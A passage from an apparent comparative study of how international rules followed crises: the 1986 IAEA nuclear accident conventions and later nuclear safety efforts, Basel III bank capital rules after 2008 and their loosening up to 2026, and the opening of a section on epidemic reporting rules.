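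Article 2 requires the state to notify the IAEA and every state that the accident affects or may affect "forthwith". It must tell them what kind of accident it was and when and where it happened. It can notify other states directly or through the agency, and Article 4 requires the agency to pass the warning on. The state must then promptly supply the information listed in Article 5, including the assumed cause, the amount and composition of the release, the height it reached, the weather, radiation monitoring results, and any measures to protect people outside the plant. It must update this information as the emergency develops, but it need only provide what it has, and it can ask recipients to keep it confidential.

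The remaining articles are mostly practical. Under Article 6, the state should answer follow-up questions promptly, as far as reasonably practicable. Under Article 7, every party must name a contact point available around the clock. Article 8 lets a country that has no nuclear activities, but borders a nuclear country outside the convention, ask the IAEA to study a radiation monitoring system for it. Article 9 allows neighbours to make more detailed arrangements, as Finland and the Soviet Union did in January 1987. A party can leave on a year's notice. The convention provides for no inspections and sets no penalty for failing to report an accident.

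The convention's weak point is the phrase "radiological safety significance", which it does not define. The Dutch expert pointed out that this leaves the state that had the accident to judge, at least at first, whether a release is significant and how likely it is to reach other states. Italy, Austria and Switzerland had proposed a more objective trigger, under which any state that took emergency measures to protect its own population would also have had to warn other states. Several delegations objected that this went beyond the Board's instructions. GAO reported that France and Italy feared the final wording would permit the same delay as at Chernobyl.

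American officials defended leaving the phrase undefined. They told GAO that a numerical threshold would need almost instant calculations when data are poor or unavailable, and that a fixed definition might discourage early reporting. The argument has some merit, since a government that has to prove a release has crossed a threshold can wait for more measurements. But the undefined phrase leaves more room for a government that wants to say nothing, and countries wrote the convention because of such a government.

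### Weapons, reservations and the last day of drafting

A dispute over whether to include nuclear weapons almost prevented an agreement. Most delegations wanted the convention to cover every accident, whatever its source. India's expert observed that if weapons were as safe as their owners said, the nuclear powers would have almost nothing to report and so no reason to object. GAO writes that most of the nuclear-weapon states resisted having to disclose sensitive information about minor accidents. In the IAEA record, however, Australia's expert recalled that three of the five nuclear-weapon states had favoured the broadest possible coverage from the start, and Iran's expert blamed "the same two countries" for blocking it. The American expert said that, until the day before the final session, he had been instructed to oppose any inclusion of weapons activities, even by implication.

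The chairman, the Dutch diplomat van Gorkom, found a compromise on the last day. Under Article 3, states "may" give notice of accidents that Article 1 does not cover. The five nuclear-weapon states then declared that they would report such accidents voluntarily. The binding duty to report therefore covers a submarine's reactor, but only the voluntary pledge covers a warhead on board. India's expert thought the draft suffered from "congenital defects" but did not block it.

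Neither convention has a general article on reservations, which are declarations that exempt a state from part of a treaty it joins. But both let a state opt out of the procedure for settling disputes, which otherwise ends in arbitration or at the International Court of Justice, and the Soviet Union, the United States and China were among those that did. The assistance convention also let states opt out of other rules. According to GAO, France, Ireland, Norway and Turkey rejected those on legal immunity for foreign helpers, and China, France, Ireland and the Netherlands rejected those on claims and compensation. None of these declarations affected the central duty to notify, probably because the drafters had already removed what governments objected to most.

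### Voluntary guidelines become law

The experts wrote two treaties in four weeks because the IAEA had already published most of what they needed. The agency and the Nordic countries had made a mutual assistance agreement in 1963, and according to the IAEA Bulletin (1986), it was still the only one of its kind when Chernobyl exploded. In 1967, the agency also sent member states model agreements that they could adopt with their neighbours.

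In a 1982 IAEA questionnaire, 44 of 56 countries said they might need outside help with a major radiation accident, according to GAO (1985). The United States proposed a convention in 1981 and pressed for one until 1984, but other governments declined. GAO reports that many thought a convention would intrude on national jurisdiction, and some were content with guidelines.

The IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) recommended that the country asking for help should direct the work on its territory, pay the helpers' costs unless the two sides agreed otherwise, and protect them from legal claims. The assistance convention adopted the same basic scheme. The guidelines stressed that no state had to offer help. The convention goes only slightly further, by requiring a state that receives a request to decide promptly whether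 it can help and to reply.

The resemblance is even closer for notification. The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) defined a reportable event as an actual or possible release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". Article 1 of the notification convention repeats that phrase. Article 5 expands the guidelines' list of information to provide, and the round-the-clock contact points and the confidentiality rule also come from the guidelines. One group of government experts, including Soviet and American ones, had therefore already approved the disputed phrase before Chernobyl.

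The convention turned the guidelines' "should" into "shall" and differed from them in two other ways. It covers any state that a release might reach, whereas the guidelines were for neighbouring states that chose to make an arrangement. The guidelines' practical test for a warning was whether a plant's emergency planning zone extended across a border, which would not have helped Sweden, more than a thousand kilometres from Chernobyl. The convention also leaves out much of the preparation that the guidelines recommended, such as joint emergency plans, exercises, compatible measurements and frequent tests of the communication links. When Iran proposed that the convention at least mention advance planning, the United States objected.

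The guidelines also help to show how much the shock contributed. Governments had considered and rejected a proposed convention between 1981 and 1984. By 1986 the published guidelines already contained the technical content, and Chernobyl made governments willing to be bound by it. The evidence that a shock led to agreement is stronger here than for the 1963 test ban, which had other plausible causes.

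### What governments refused to accept

According to the IAEA record, Belgium's representative at the special session in September named three problems that Chernobyl had exposed: the lack of organised information exchange, poor cooperation on standards for contaminated food, and the need for common safety criteria for nuclear facilities. The conventions dealt with the first but did nothing to make another explosion less likely.

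Austria, Finland and West Germany wanted binding safety standards enforced by inspections. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, thought it might be feasible to turn some of the agency's voluntary standards into minimum rules. In November 1986, the agency put the question to more than 170 experts from 48 countries, who concluded that binding rules were unnecessary and that safety should remain mainly a national responsibility. The American ambassador to the IAEA described safety standards and inspections as "jealously guarded national prerogatives". American officials also argued that governments negotiating binding standards would settle on the lowest common denominator, and that inspecting nearly 400 reactors of many designs would cost too much.

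Some of these objections were reasonable, but the voluntary system was not working well. In a 1983 IAEA survey, only nine of the countries that replied had officially endorsed the agency's standards or used them as regulatory requirements.

The conventions also left out compensation. Several experts at the drafting meeting, including those from Austria and Luxembourg, regretted that the texts did not cover the liability of the state where an accident happened. Luxembourg's expert noted that a country could contaminate its neighbour, help with the clean-up and then charge the neighbour for the help. The Soviet Union never compensated other countries for their losses from Chernobyl.

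Binding safety duties came only with the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which states adopted in June 1994, more than eight years after the accident, and which entered into force in October 1996. Because of Chernobyl, Western governments were worried about the ageing Soviet-designed reactors of Eastern Europe, but it took the collapse of the Soviet Union to make a treaty possible.

The convention covers civil nuclear power plants on land. It requires each party to have safety laws, a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, emergency plans and regular safety assessments. If a country cannot bring an old plant up to standard, it should close the plant "as soon as practically possible", but it may consider its energy needs and the economic consequences when setting the date. The convention has no inspectors or sanctions and relies on peer review for enforcement. Every three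 years, the parties submit reports on their own compliance, send one another written questions and discuss the answers at a closed meeting in Vienna.

### Three Mile Island and the operators' institutes

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The containment building held almost all of the radioactivity. The accident caused no measurable harm in other countries, and most studies have found no clear effect on the health of people nearby.

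The American response was still large. A commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, blamed poor training, confusing control rooms and a complacent regulator. The government tightened its rules on all three, and in December 1979 the companies that ran nuclear plants set up their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends teams of experienced staff to inspect each plant, grades its performance and presents the results to the chief executives of all the companies together. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because the companies believed that an accident at one plant could put them all out of business. Rees also stressed that INPO's influence depended on the government regulator, which could close a plant whose managers ignored INPO's advice.

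Foreign governments sent observers and reviewed their own plants. The IAEA shifted its attention from reactor design to how people operated reactors. In 1983 it started sending review teams to plants, but only at a government's invitation, and it gave the results only to that government. The teams had made 16 visits by April 1987. The American campaign for an emergency convention began two years after the accident, so Three Mile Island may have helped produce a treaty proposal, but it did not produce a treaty.

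Chernobyl led nuclear operators to extend INPO's model internationally. In May 1989, operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Its members inspect one another's plants, share reports of accidents and near misses, and keep the detailed findings private. This allowed Western engineers to visit Soviet-designed reactors several years before the Convention on Nuclear Safety existed. Because WANO is a private association, it needed no ratification and raised fewer questions of sovereignty. However, no international regulator backs WANO, so a government that tolerates a bad plant can also tolerate an operator that ignores WANO.

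### Fukushima and the failed amendment

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Japan gave the accident the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents, the same as Chernobyl. More than 150,000 people left their homes. However, most of the radioactive material that reached the air blew over the Pacific, and other countries received very little.

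The Convention on Nuclear Safety required countries to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. Japan joined in the 1990s, but its regulator still belonged to the ministry that promoted the industry. This fault was well known, yet peer review failed to correct it, and Japan created an independent regulator only after the Fukushima accident.

Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, suggested in June 2011 that the agency review the safety of one in ten reactors, picked at random, over three years. Governments would not accept this. The action plan they endorsed in September encouraged countries to invite reviewers but did not require them to.

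In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a binding amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. It would have required countries to design new plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminated the surrounding land for a long time. Countries would also have had to use these aims to identify improvements at existing plants, which could be very expensive for those with many old reactors. The United States and Russia were among the opponents. American officials argued that ratification would take years and leave the parties with different obligations.

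A diplomatic conference in Vienna on 9 February 2015 could not agree on the amendment. It instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which turned much the same aims into guiding principles for the parties. Under the declaration, existing plants should get improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". The parties promised to discuss the principles in their peer reviews, but the declaration is not binding. The European Union had put a similar objective into binding law in July 2014. Its members already shared courts and a legislature, and they did not need consent from the United States or Russia.

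### Why Chernobyl produced treaties

| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in other countries | None measurable | Widespread contamination, food bans | Very slight |
| Main fault in international rules | None obvious | No general treaty duty to warn others | Existing safety duties were vague |
| Text available at the time | Model assistance agreements from 1967 | Detailed guidelines from 1984 and 1985 | No agreed amendment |
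| New international measures | Voluntary reviews | Two conventions within five months | Action plan, then a declaration |

This comparison weakens the IAEA as an explanation more than any other. The agency also existed in 1979 and 2011, so its existence cannot explain why only Chernobyl led to new treaties. It does help explain why the 1986 conventions were negotiated so quickly. The Soviet Union and the United States were both members, the agency's staff prepared first drafts, and its General Conference could adopt the result. Without the agency, governments would have had to agree on a forum before negotiating.

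Cross-border harm fits the three cases better. Chernobyl's fallout left dozens of governments with angry citizens and contaminated food but no control over the plant. Sweden restricted grazing to keep radioactive iodine and caesium out of milk. After Three Mile Island and Fukushima, most other governments could treat the accident as another country's problem. But cross-border harm cannot explain what the treaties covered. The countries hit by the fallout had at least as much interest in reactor safety and compensation as in a warning, yet they got neither safety rules nor compensation. This fits Fearon's point that a disaster weakens the bargaining position of the countries it hits.

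The lack of a duty to warn was also unusually easy to see and to fix. Anyone could understand that Moscow should have told Stockholm, and sending a warning costs a government little, whereas binding safety standards would have required expensive changes at hundreds of plants. This difference in cost probably mattered as much as how easy the gap was to see. Fukushima exposed a serious fault too, but correcting it would have meant rebuilding parts of old reactors or letting outsiders judge national regulators.

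Soviet openness is harder to assess, because secrecy came first and caused much of the outrage. Gorbachev's government then had reason to cooperate, since it wanted to repair its reputation. According to the GAO report, foreign criticism softened once the government had promised a full account of the accident. Soviet diplomats also asked for more than the conventions. In the IAEA record of the special session, Hungary's delegate called the conventions a first step and recalled a Soviet proposal for a comprehensive international system.

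But the Soviet Union was not fully open about the cause. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) uses Politburo documents to show that the leadership knew by July 1986 that the reactor's design was partly to blame. Soviet scientists still put most of the blame on the operators in their report in Vienna the following month, and the IAEA's advisers did not substantially revise their own account until 1992. The conventions did not depend on knowing the cause, since a duty to warn other countries is useful whatever destroyed the reactor, but a treaty on reactor design would have needed the information that Moscow was withholding.

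Soviet consent was probably necessary for the notification convention to mean much, but it cannot have been sufficient, since Japan was far more open in 2011 and no treaty followed. The best explanation for the 1986 conventions is that Chernobyl harmed many countries and experts had already written down an easy remedy. Timing also mattered. Negotiators had a complete draft less than four months after Chernobyl, while Switzerland submitted its amendment nearly three years after Fukushima, when most governments had other concerns.

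### The notification convention in use

No accident since Chernobyl has tested the conventions under the same conditions, with a large release crossing many borders and a government trying to hide it. Japan informed the IAEA about Fukushima on the first day and reported regularly afterwards, but in April 2011 South Korea complained that it had not been told before Japan began releasing slightly radioactive water into the sea.

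Some governments have given warnings the convention did not require. When a reactor at Krško in Slovenia lost cooling water in June 2008, the authorities alerted the IAEA and the European Union, although no radioactivity escaped. They also sent Austria a form that described the event as an exercise, a mistake that the joint drills in the 1985 guidelines might have prevented.

A more troubling case came in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that does not occur naturally. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of a source, and none reported an accident. In 2019, a large group of scientists concluded that the cloud had most likely come from the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia's southern Urals, which Russia denied. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to endanger health. Even if Russia was the source,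 it could therefore have argued that the release had no "radiological safety significance" abroad and that it had no duty to report it. The Dutch expert had described this difficulty in 1986.

Governments have used the assistance convention more readily, because a country that needs help benefits from asking for it. Brazil used it in 1987, after scavengers in Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine and four people died.

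The war in Ukraine has created a situation the drafters barely discussed. Russian troops occupied the Chernobyl site on 24 February 2022 and the Zaporizhzhya nuclear power station, the largest in Europe, on 4 March. Ukraine's regulator has informed the IAEA about its nuclear sites since the first day of the invasion, and the agency has passed the reports on to the world. Despite shelling, repeated power cuts and a drone strike in February 2025 on the shelter over the ruined Chernobyl reactor, the agency has detected no release large enough to threaten another country. The reporting channels can therefore work in a war, but the binding duty to report has not been seriously tested.

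It is also unclear who would have to give the warning. Article 1 refers to a state's own facilities and to those of people or companies under its "jurisdiction or control". Zaporizhzhya belongs to Ukraine under international law, but Russia controls the site and its staff. Both countries are parties to the convention, so there is a good case that each would have to notify, though they would probably disagree about the cause. In 1986, Australia's expert said for the record that "accident" should include sabotage and terrorist attacks, but the text does not settle the point.

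In March 2022, Ukraine's regulator lost its normal telephone and email links with staff at Zaporizhzhya. The government could not report events at the plant that it did not know about, and the convention gives the IAEA no right to go and look. The agency had to negotiate access with both sides, and its experts did not reach the plant until 1 September, six months after Russia took it.

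## The 2008 financial crisis and the rewriting of international bank rules

The 1986 nuclear conventions were treaties that required little of governments. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments signed no treaty, but by December 2010 they had agreed on rules that forced banks around the world to find hundreds of billions of dollars in new capital. Enough time has passed since then to see what happens to such rules once the fear has gone.

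American banks had lent heavily to home buyers who could not repay, and financial firms around the world had bought securities backed by those loans. When house prices fell, nobody could tell which firms were carrying the losses, so banks became reluctant to lend to one another. On 15 September 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and credit markets froze within days.

### What capital is and why countries hesitate to require more

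Capital is a bank's own money, as opposed to money it has borrowed. It comes mainly from shareholders, who buy shares or leave profits in the business, and the bank never has to repay it. If loans go bad, the shareholders take the loss first, and a bank becomes insolvent when its losses exceed its capital. A bank lends out its capital like the rest of its funds rather than keeping it in a vault.

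Regulators compare a bank's capital with its *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which each asset counts according to its presumed risk. Under the standard weights in force before the crisis, a $100 loan to a company with no credit rating counted as $100, a $100 mortgage as $35, and a loan to a highly rated government as zero.

Capital is an expensive way for a bank to fund itself because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors. Lower requirements may therefore increase lending, but they also make failures more likely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026). If shareholders want 10% a year and lenders want 4%, replacing 5 dollars of borrowed money with capital costs the bank 30 cents a year. If that capital supports 100 dollars of loans, the bank has to charge 0.3 percentage points more interest to cover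 this, and a foreign competitor under laxer rules can undercut it.

The economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig, in *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013), argue that banks exaggerate the cost of holding more capital, because shareholders should accept a lower return from a safer bank. But governments that fear losing business to a foreign financial centre tend to believe the banks. Each would prefer that all countries required more capital but hesitates to go first. In terms of the signing threshold, the cost of joining, c, falls as other countries join.

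### A loss of three dollars

Before the crisis, international rules required banks to hold total capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, but common equity, the ordinary shareholders' money, had to make up only about 2 percentage points of that. The rest could include certain kinds of long-term debt, which absorbed few losses while a bank was still running. Basel III, agreed in December 2010, raised the minimum for common equity to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets and added a "capital conservation buffer" of 2.5%.

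If a bank with 100 dollars of risk-weighted assets holds the old minimum of 2 dollars of common equity and loses 3 dollars, the loss wipes out its shareholders, and the remaining 1 dollar falls on its other investors and lenders. Anyone who expects this has reason to withdraw money early, which can make the bank fail sooner.

Under Basel III, the same bank would start with 7 dollars of equity and still have 4 after the loss. It could pay everyone it owed, but its equity would be only 4% of its risk-weighted assets. The loss would have used up the whole buffer and taken the bank below the 4.5% minimum. It could get back to the minimum by raising 50 cents from investors or by cutting its risk-weighted assets to about 89 dollars. Getting back to the full 7% would take 3 dollars of new equity or a cut to about 57 dollars. If many banks chose to cut their assets at once, businesses and households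 would lose credit in the middle of a recession.

The buffer works better with a smaller loss. A loss of 1.50 dollars would leave the bank with a ratio of 5.5%, still above the minimum. The bank could keep operating but would have to retain 80% of its earnings until it had rebuilt some of the buffer, which would limit dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

Capital ratios also have limits as a measure of safety. Lehman reported a ratio of about 11% for its broader "Tier 1" capital shortly before it failed, but it had relied on short-term loans that its lenders stopped renewing. At the height of the crisis, many investors stopped believing banks' risk-weighted figures, according to the *History of the Basel Committee*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Basel III therefore added a leverage ratio, which compares capital with all of a bank's assets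 regardless of risk, and required banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress.

### From Lehman to Basel III

| Date | Step | Months after Lehman | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | First G20 leaders' summit, Washington | 2 | Political pledges |
| April 2009 | Financial Stability Board, London summit | 6½ | Body without legal powers |
| September 2009 | Derivatives commitments, Pittsburgh summit | 12 | Political pledges |
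| July 2010 | Dodd-Frank Act | 22 | United States law |
| December 2010 | Basel III | 27 | International standard |

The G20 is a group of large economies that includes China, India and Brazil. Its finance ministers had met since 1999, but its heads of government first met in November 2008. They agreed on a plan for financial reform and promised not to raise new trade barriers for a year. At the London summit in April 2009, they announced 1.1 trillion dollars of support for the world economy, mostly through the International Monetary Fund. They also turned the Financial Stability Forum, a committee of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, into the Financial Stability Board (FSB), with more members and a broader mandate to coordinate financial rules.

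The Pittsburgh commitments concerned derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the survival of a company. Before the crisis, firms mostly traded them privately, so regulators could not see who owed what to whom. The G20 leaders promised that by the end of 2012 standardised derivatives would pass through central clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and collect security from both. Most countries missed the deadline, but the share of interest rate derivatives cleared this way rose from about a quarter in 2009 to well over half by 2017.

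The Dodd-Frank Act was the main American response. It required large banks to undergo annual stress tests, which estimate their losses in an imagined recession. It also gave the government a way to wind up a large failing financial firm, moved derivatives into clearing houses, restricted banks' trading on their own account, and created a consumer protection agency. The law professor Elizabeth Warren, a good example of a policy entrepreneur, had proposed that agency in 2007, before the crisis peaked.

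Basel III took the most international bargaining. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets bank standards, announced an outline in July 2010 and noted in a footnote that one country had reserved its position. Press reports identified it as Germany, whose banks were short of common equity. The final deal gave banks until 2019 to meet the requirements in full. The long transition made it easier for reluctant governments to agree, but it also delayed much of the cost until after public attention had faded.

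### What earlier crises had left behind

The Basel Committee was created in response to a bank failure. On the afternoon of 26 June 1974, German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a medium-sized bank in Cologne that traded heavily in foreign currency. Its trading partners had already paid it German marks that day but never received the dollars they were owed in New York, where it was still morning. Citéco's *Collapse of the Herstatt Bank in Germany* describes how lending between banks in New York then stopped, which nearly brought down other institutions. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up the Committee before the end of the year. The BIS's *History* also attributes the Committee's creation to the collapse of Franklin National Bank in the United States.

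The Committee's first agreement, the Concordat of 1975, divided responsibility for supervising banks' foreign branches between the home and the host country. The economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote a history of the Committee, found that the governors had been more worried about the turmoil in currency markets and whether international flows of money could continue. Like Congress after the Columbine shootings, the Committee agreed on what it was able to settle. Herstatt's failure had been so damaging because the two halves of a currency trade were settled at different times. In 2002, large banks finally opened a joint service that settles both halves at the same moment.

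A Latin American debt crisis in the early 1980s led the Basel Committee to take up the question of how much capital banks should hold. According to the BIS, the Committee's members wanted to strengthen banks and to remove the competitive advantage enjoyed by banks in countries with low capital requirements. This led to Basel I in 1988, which set the 8% minimum capital ratio. The G7 governments founded the Financial Stability Forum in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis.

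Work on much of the content had also begun before Lehman failed. The Forum had published 67 recommendations in April 2008, and the Washington action plan overlapped with many of them. The Basel Committee issued new principles on banks' access to cash the month Lehman failed. Some tightening was therefore likely anyway, but Lehman's failure seems to have made it faster and much more ambitious. Basel II, the previous version of the rules, took almost six years to prepare in calmer times, whereas the Committee published Basel III 27 months after Lehman failed. The last part of Basel III, which dealt with how banks calculate their risks, took until 2017.

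### How rules that are not treaties bind banks

Basel III is an agreement among central banks and bank supervisors, not a binding treaty. No government signed or ratified it, and no court can enforce it against a state. The Basel Committee's charter commits members from 28 jurisdictions to apply its standards in full to their internationally active banks, but the Committee has no legal authority over its members.

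The standards become binding when national authorities turn them into law. The European Union passed legislation to adopt Basel III in 2013, and American regulators issued rules the same year under their existing powers. From then on, a bank that fell below the minimum was breaking domestic law, and its supervisor could stop it paying dividends or, in the end, close it.

The Committee tracks each member's progress in adopting the standard, and teams drawn from other members review the national rules in detail and grade how well they match it. In 2014, reviewers found the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, mainly because of concessions for loans to small businesses and for some derivatives. The EU kept the concessions and faced no formal penalty. But the Committee publishes its reviews, so investors and foreign supervisors can see which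 countries' rules fall short. The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, by contrast, discuss one another's reports in private. Between 2012 and 2016, many Committee members corrected their rules during a review.

This system needs no ratification, which saved years, but regulators can also loosen many of the rules by the same procedure they used to make them, without withdrawing from a treaty.

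By 2018, the Committee reported that all its member jurisdictions had the new capital minimums, the conservation buffer and the 30-day liquidity rule in force. Under Basel III's definitions, the average common equity ratio of large international banks rose from about 7% in 2011 to about 13% a decade later, a more measurable change in behaviour than most treaties that followed a disaster have produced.

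### Whether the system worked

The American political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *The System Worked* (2014) that global economic institutions passed their hardest test since the 1930s. World trade and industrial output fell about as steeply in the first year of the crisis as they had after 1929, but they began to recover in 2009, whereas the earlier slump continued for three years. Drezner also points to how quickly governments expanded their main economic forum from the G7 to the G20, enlarged the IMF and agreed on Basel III. The World Bank found in early 2009 that 17 of the G20 members had already raised trade barriers despite their pledge not to, but the barriers were small and no trade war followed.

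The Canadian political economist Eric Helleiner reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Status Quo Crisis* (2014). European leaders called in 2008 for a "new Bretton Woods", a redesign of world finance as thorough as that of 1944, but Helleiner finds that no such redesign happened. The dollar remained dominant, the FSB had a small staff and no power to compel anyone, and the new standards did not change the basic structure of global finance. The G20 was also not the main reason the crisis eased. Much of the credit belongs to the US Federal Reserve, which lent dollars to foreign central banks through "swap lines". These loans came to more than 500 billion dollars by December 2008. The Federal Reserve had begun the lending a year earlier and arranged it with each central bank separately, without asking the G20.

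Drezner and Helleiner agree on many of the events, but Drezner compares the outcome with the Great Depression, while Helleiner compares it with what leaders promised and commentators expected. Their real disagreement is over causes, and Helleiner has the stronger case about the emergency itself. Even without a summit, the Federal Reserve would have had good reason to lend, since foreign banks short of dollars would have dumped American assets. Much of the G20's stimulus spending also came from plans that governments had already made at home.

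Drezner's case is better on bank rules. More than doubling the minimum for common equity and adding a buffer on top is a substantial change, even if the institutions that agreed on it were old. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the think tank Chatham House. They write that the success of the response is disputed but the scale of the reforms is not. They also count existing institutions among the conditions for an effective response to a crisis.

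### How the rules loosened

Congress began to relax the American rules ten years after Lehman collapsed. Dodd-Frank had applied tougher supervision to banks with more than 50 billion dollars in assets. A bipartisan law in May 2018 raised the automatic threshold to 250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide how to treat banks between 100 and 250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve eased the rules for most banks in that range.

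Silicon Valley Bank was in that range. It had put customers' deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew 42 billion dollars in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. Signature Bank failed two days later and First Republic in May, while the Swiss government arranged an emergency takeover of Credit Suisse by its rival UBS. Credit Suisse had reported a common equity ratio of about 14%, twice the basic Basel III requirement, but its customers had lost confidence in it.

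People disagree about whether the 2018 law was to blame. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers first, but also found that looser rules and less assertive supervision had contributed. Defenders of the law reply that recent stress tests had concentrated on falling interest rates, so even a bank that passed them could have been vulnerable to rising ones. A later independent review blamed divided authority between the Federal Reserve's board in Washington and its regional banks, according to the Chinese newspaper Securities Times (2026).

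For a few months, the failures strengthened the case for stricter rules. In July 2023, American regulators proposed to implement the 2017 part of Basel III, often called the "endgame", and to apply much of it to all banks with more than 100 billion dollars in assets. The banks campaigned against the plan, including through television advertisements. The proposal would have raised capital requirements for the affected banks by 16%, and a softer 2024 version would have raised them by 9% for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Regulators finished neither version. By September 2025, they were preparing what Reuters (2025) called a more industry-friendly one.

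The 2023 bank failures were a similar shock to 2008, but much smaller. The American government guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, and there was no wider collapse. The guarantee protected the public but probably also removed much of the pressure for reform. The banks only had to wait for the rest to fade, as the oil companies had tried to do after the Exxon Valdez spill.

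### The position at the end of 2026

American regulators published their new proposals on 19 March 2026. At the meeting that approved them for comment, the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, said that the post-crisis rules had made banks much more resilient, but that it had been "almost two decades since the crisis" and some of the rules might need adjusting. Staff estimated at the same meeting that the proposals, together with planned changes to stress tests, would cut common equity requirements by 4.8% for the largest banks and 5.2% for other large ones (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Open Board Meeting*, 2026).

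These percentages are relative to the existing requirement. If a bank has to hold 10 dollars for every 100 dollars of risk-weighted assets, a 4.8% cut lowers its requirement to 9.52 dollars. Most of the increase in requirements since the crisis would therefore remain. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the endgame rules alone would raise the largest banks' requirements by 1.6%, but other changes would more than offset this. Regulators finalized one of those changes in November 2025, when they relaxed the leverage standards for the biggest banks (Federal Reserve, *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards*, 2025).

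There is a serious case for loosening the rules. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, argued at the March meeting that excessive requirements on low-risk lending had pushed business towards lenders outside the banking system, which regulators watch less closely. Staff expected the changes to make bank failures and systemic crises more likely only "by an immaterial amount", and noted that requirements would probably remain at least as strict as before the COVID-19 pandemic. One proposal would tighten a rule that mattered in 2023, by making banks with more than 100 billion dollars in assets count certain unrealised losses on bonds against their capital.

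The largest banks hold extra capital because their failure would damage the whole financial system. The amount depends partly on how much they rely on short-term borrowing from financial markets, the kind of funding Lehman lost. Regulators proposed cutting the weight of this factor from about 30% to 20%, the level they had originally intended. In a less reassuring exchange at the meeting, Philip Jefferson, the vice chair, asked whether such funding had become more likely to be withdrawn in a crisis. A staff member answered that the Federal Reserve's economic analysis of the proposal had not covered this, though the banks' reliance on such funding had not grown relative to their assets.

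On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve's board approved the stress test changes by six votes to one (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The board is scheduled to vote on the final capital rules on 10 December (Gayed 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*). Nine years after the Basel Committee completed the endgame, the United States is about to adopt a version of it as part of a package that lowers capital overall.

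The European Union applied most of the endgame in January 2025, with concessions on mortgages and on loans to companies without credit ratings that last into the 2030s. But it has twice postponed the part on trading risks, to January 2027, because European banks would otherwise have faced stricter rules than their American competitors. Britain has set January 2027 as the start date for most of its version, and January 2028 for the rules on banks' own models of trading risk. The Bank of England announced its latest general delay in January 2025, saying it was waiting for clarity about American plans. In December 2025 it lowered its estimate of the Tier 1 capital that the British banking system needs from 14% of risk-weighted assets to 13%.

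Switzerland, which had to deal with the collapse of Credit Suisse, has instead proposed tougher capital rules for UBS. UBS objects that its foreign competitors would not face the same burden.

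## SARS, Ebola and COVID-19 and the rules on reporting and fighting epidemics

Bank supervisors could tighten their rules without waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty, and health ministers have an even easier route. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), can adopt regulations on the spread of disease that bind every member unless it rejects them by a deadline.

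The World Health Assembly took ten years, from 1995 to 2005, to revise the International Health Regulations, and made most of the progress after SARS, an epidemic that killed fewer than 800 people. COVID-19 killed many millions, but in December 2026, almost seven years after the virus appeared, governments still cannot sign the main agreement they wrote in response.

### How SARS freed a stalled revision

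In the early 1990s, the International Health Regulations required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Many did not report even those, because other countries often responded by turning away travellers and goods. An outbreak of plague in the Indian city of Surat in 1994 killed about fifty people and cost India an estimated 2 billion dollars in trade and tourism. Ebola, which broke out in Zaire the following year, was not on the list. In May 1995, the World Health Assembly asked WHO to revise the Regulations.

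The work went slowly. WHO's staff first tried to replace the list of diseases with a list of symptoms, such as fever with bleeding, but this failed in trials. Meanwhile, they built an informal system. From 1997 they used Canadian software to search news reports for signs of outbreaks, and in 2000 they set up a network of institutes that could send experts at short notice. But the Regulations still relied on governments to report outbreaks to WHO.

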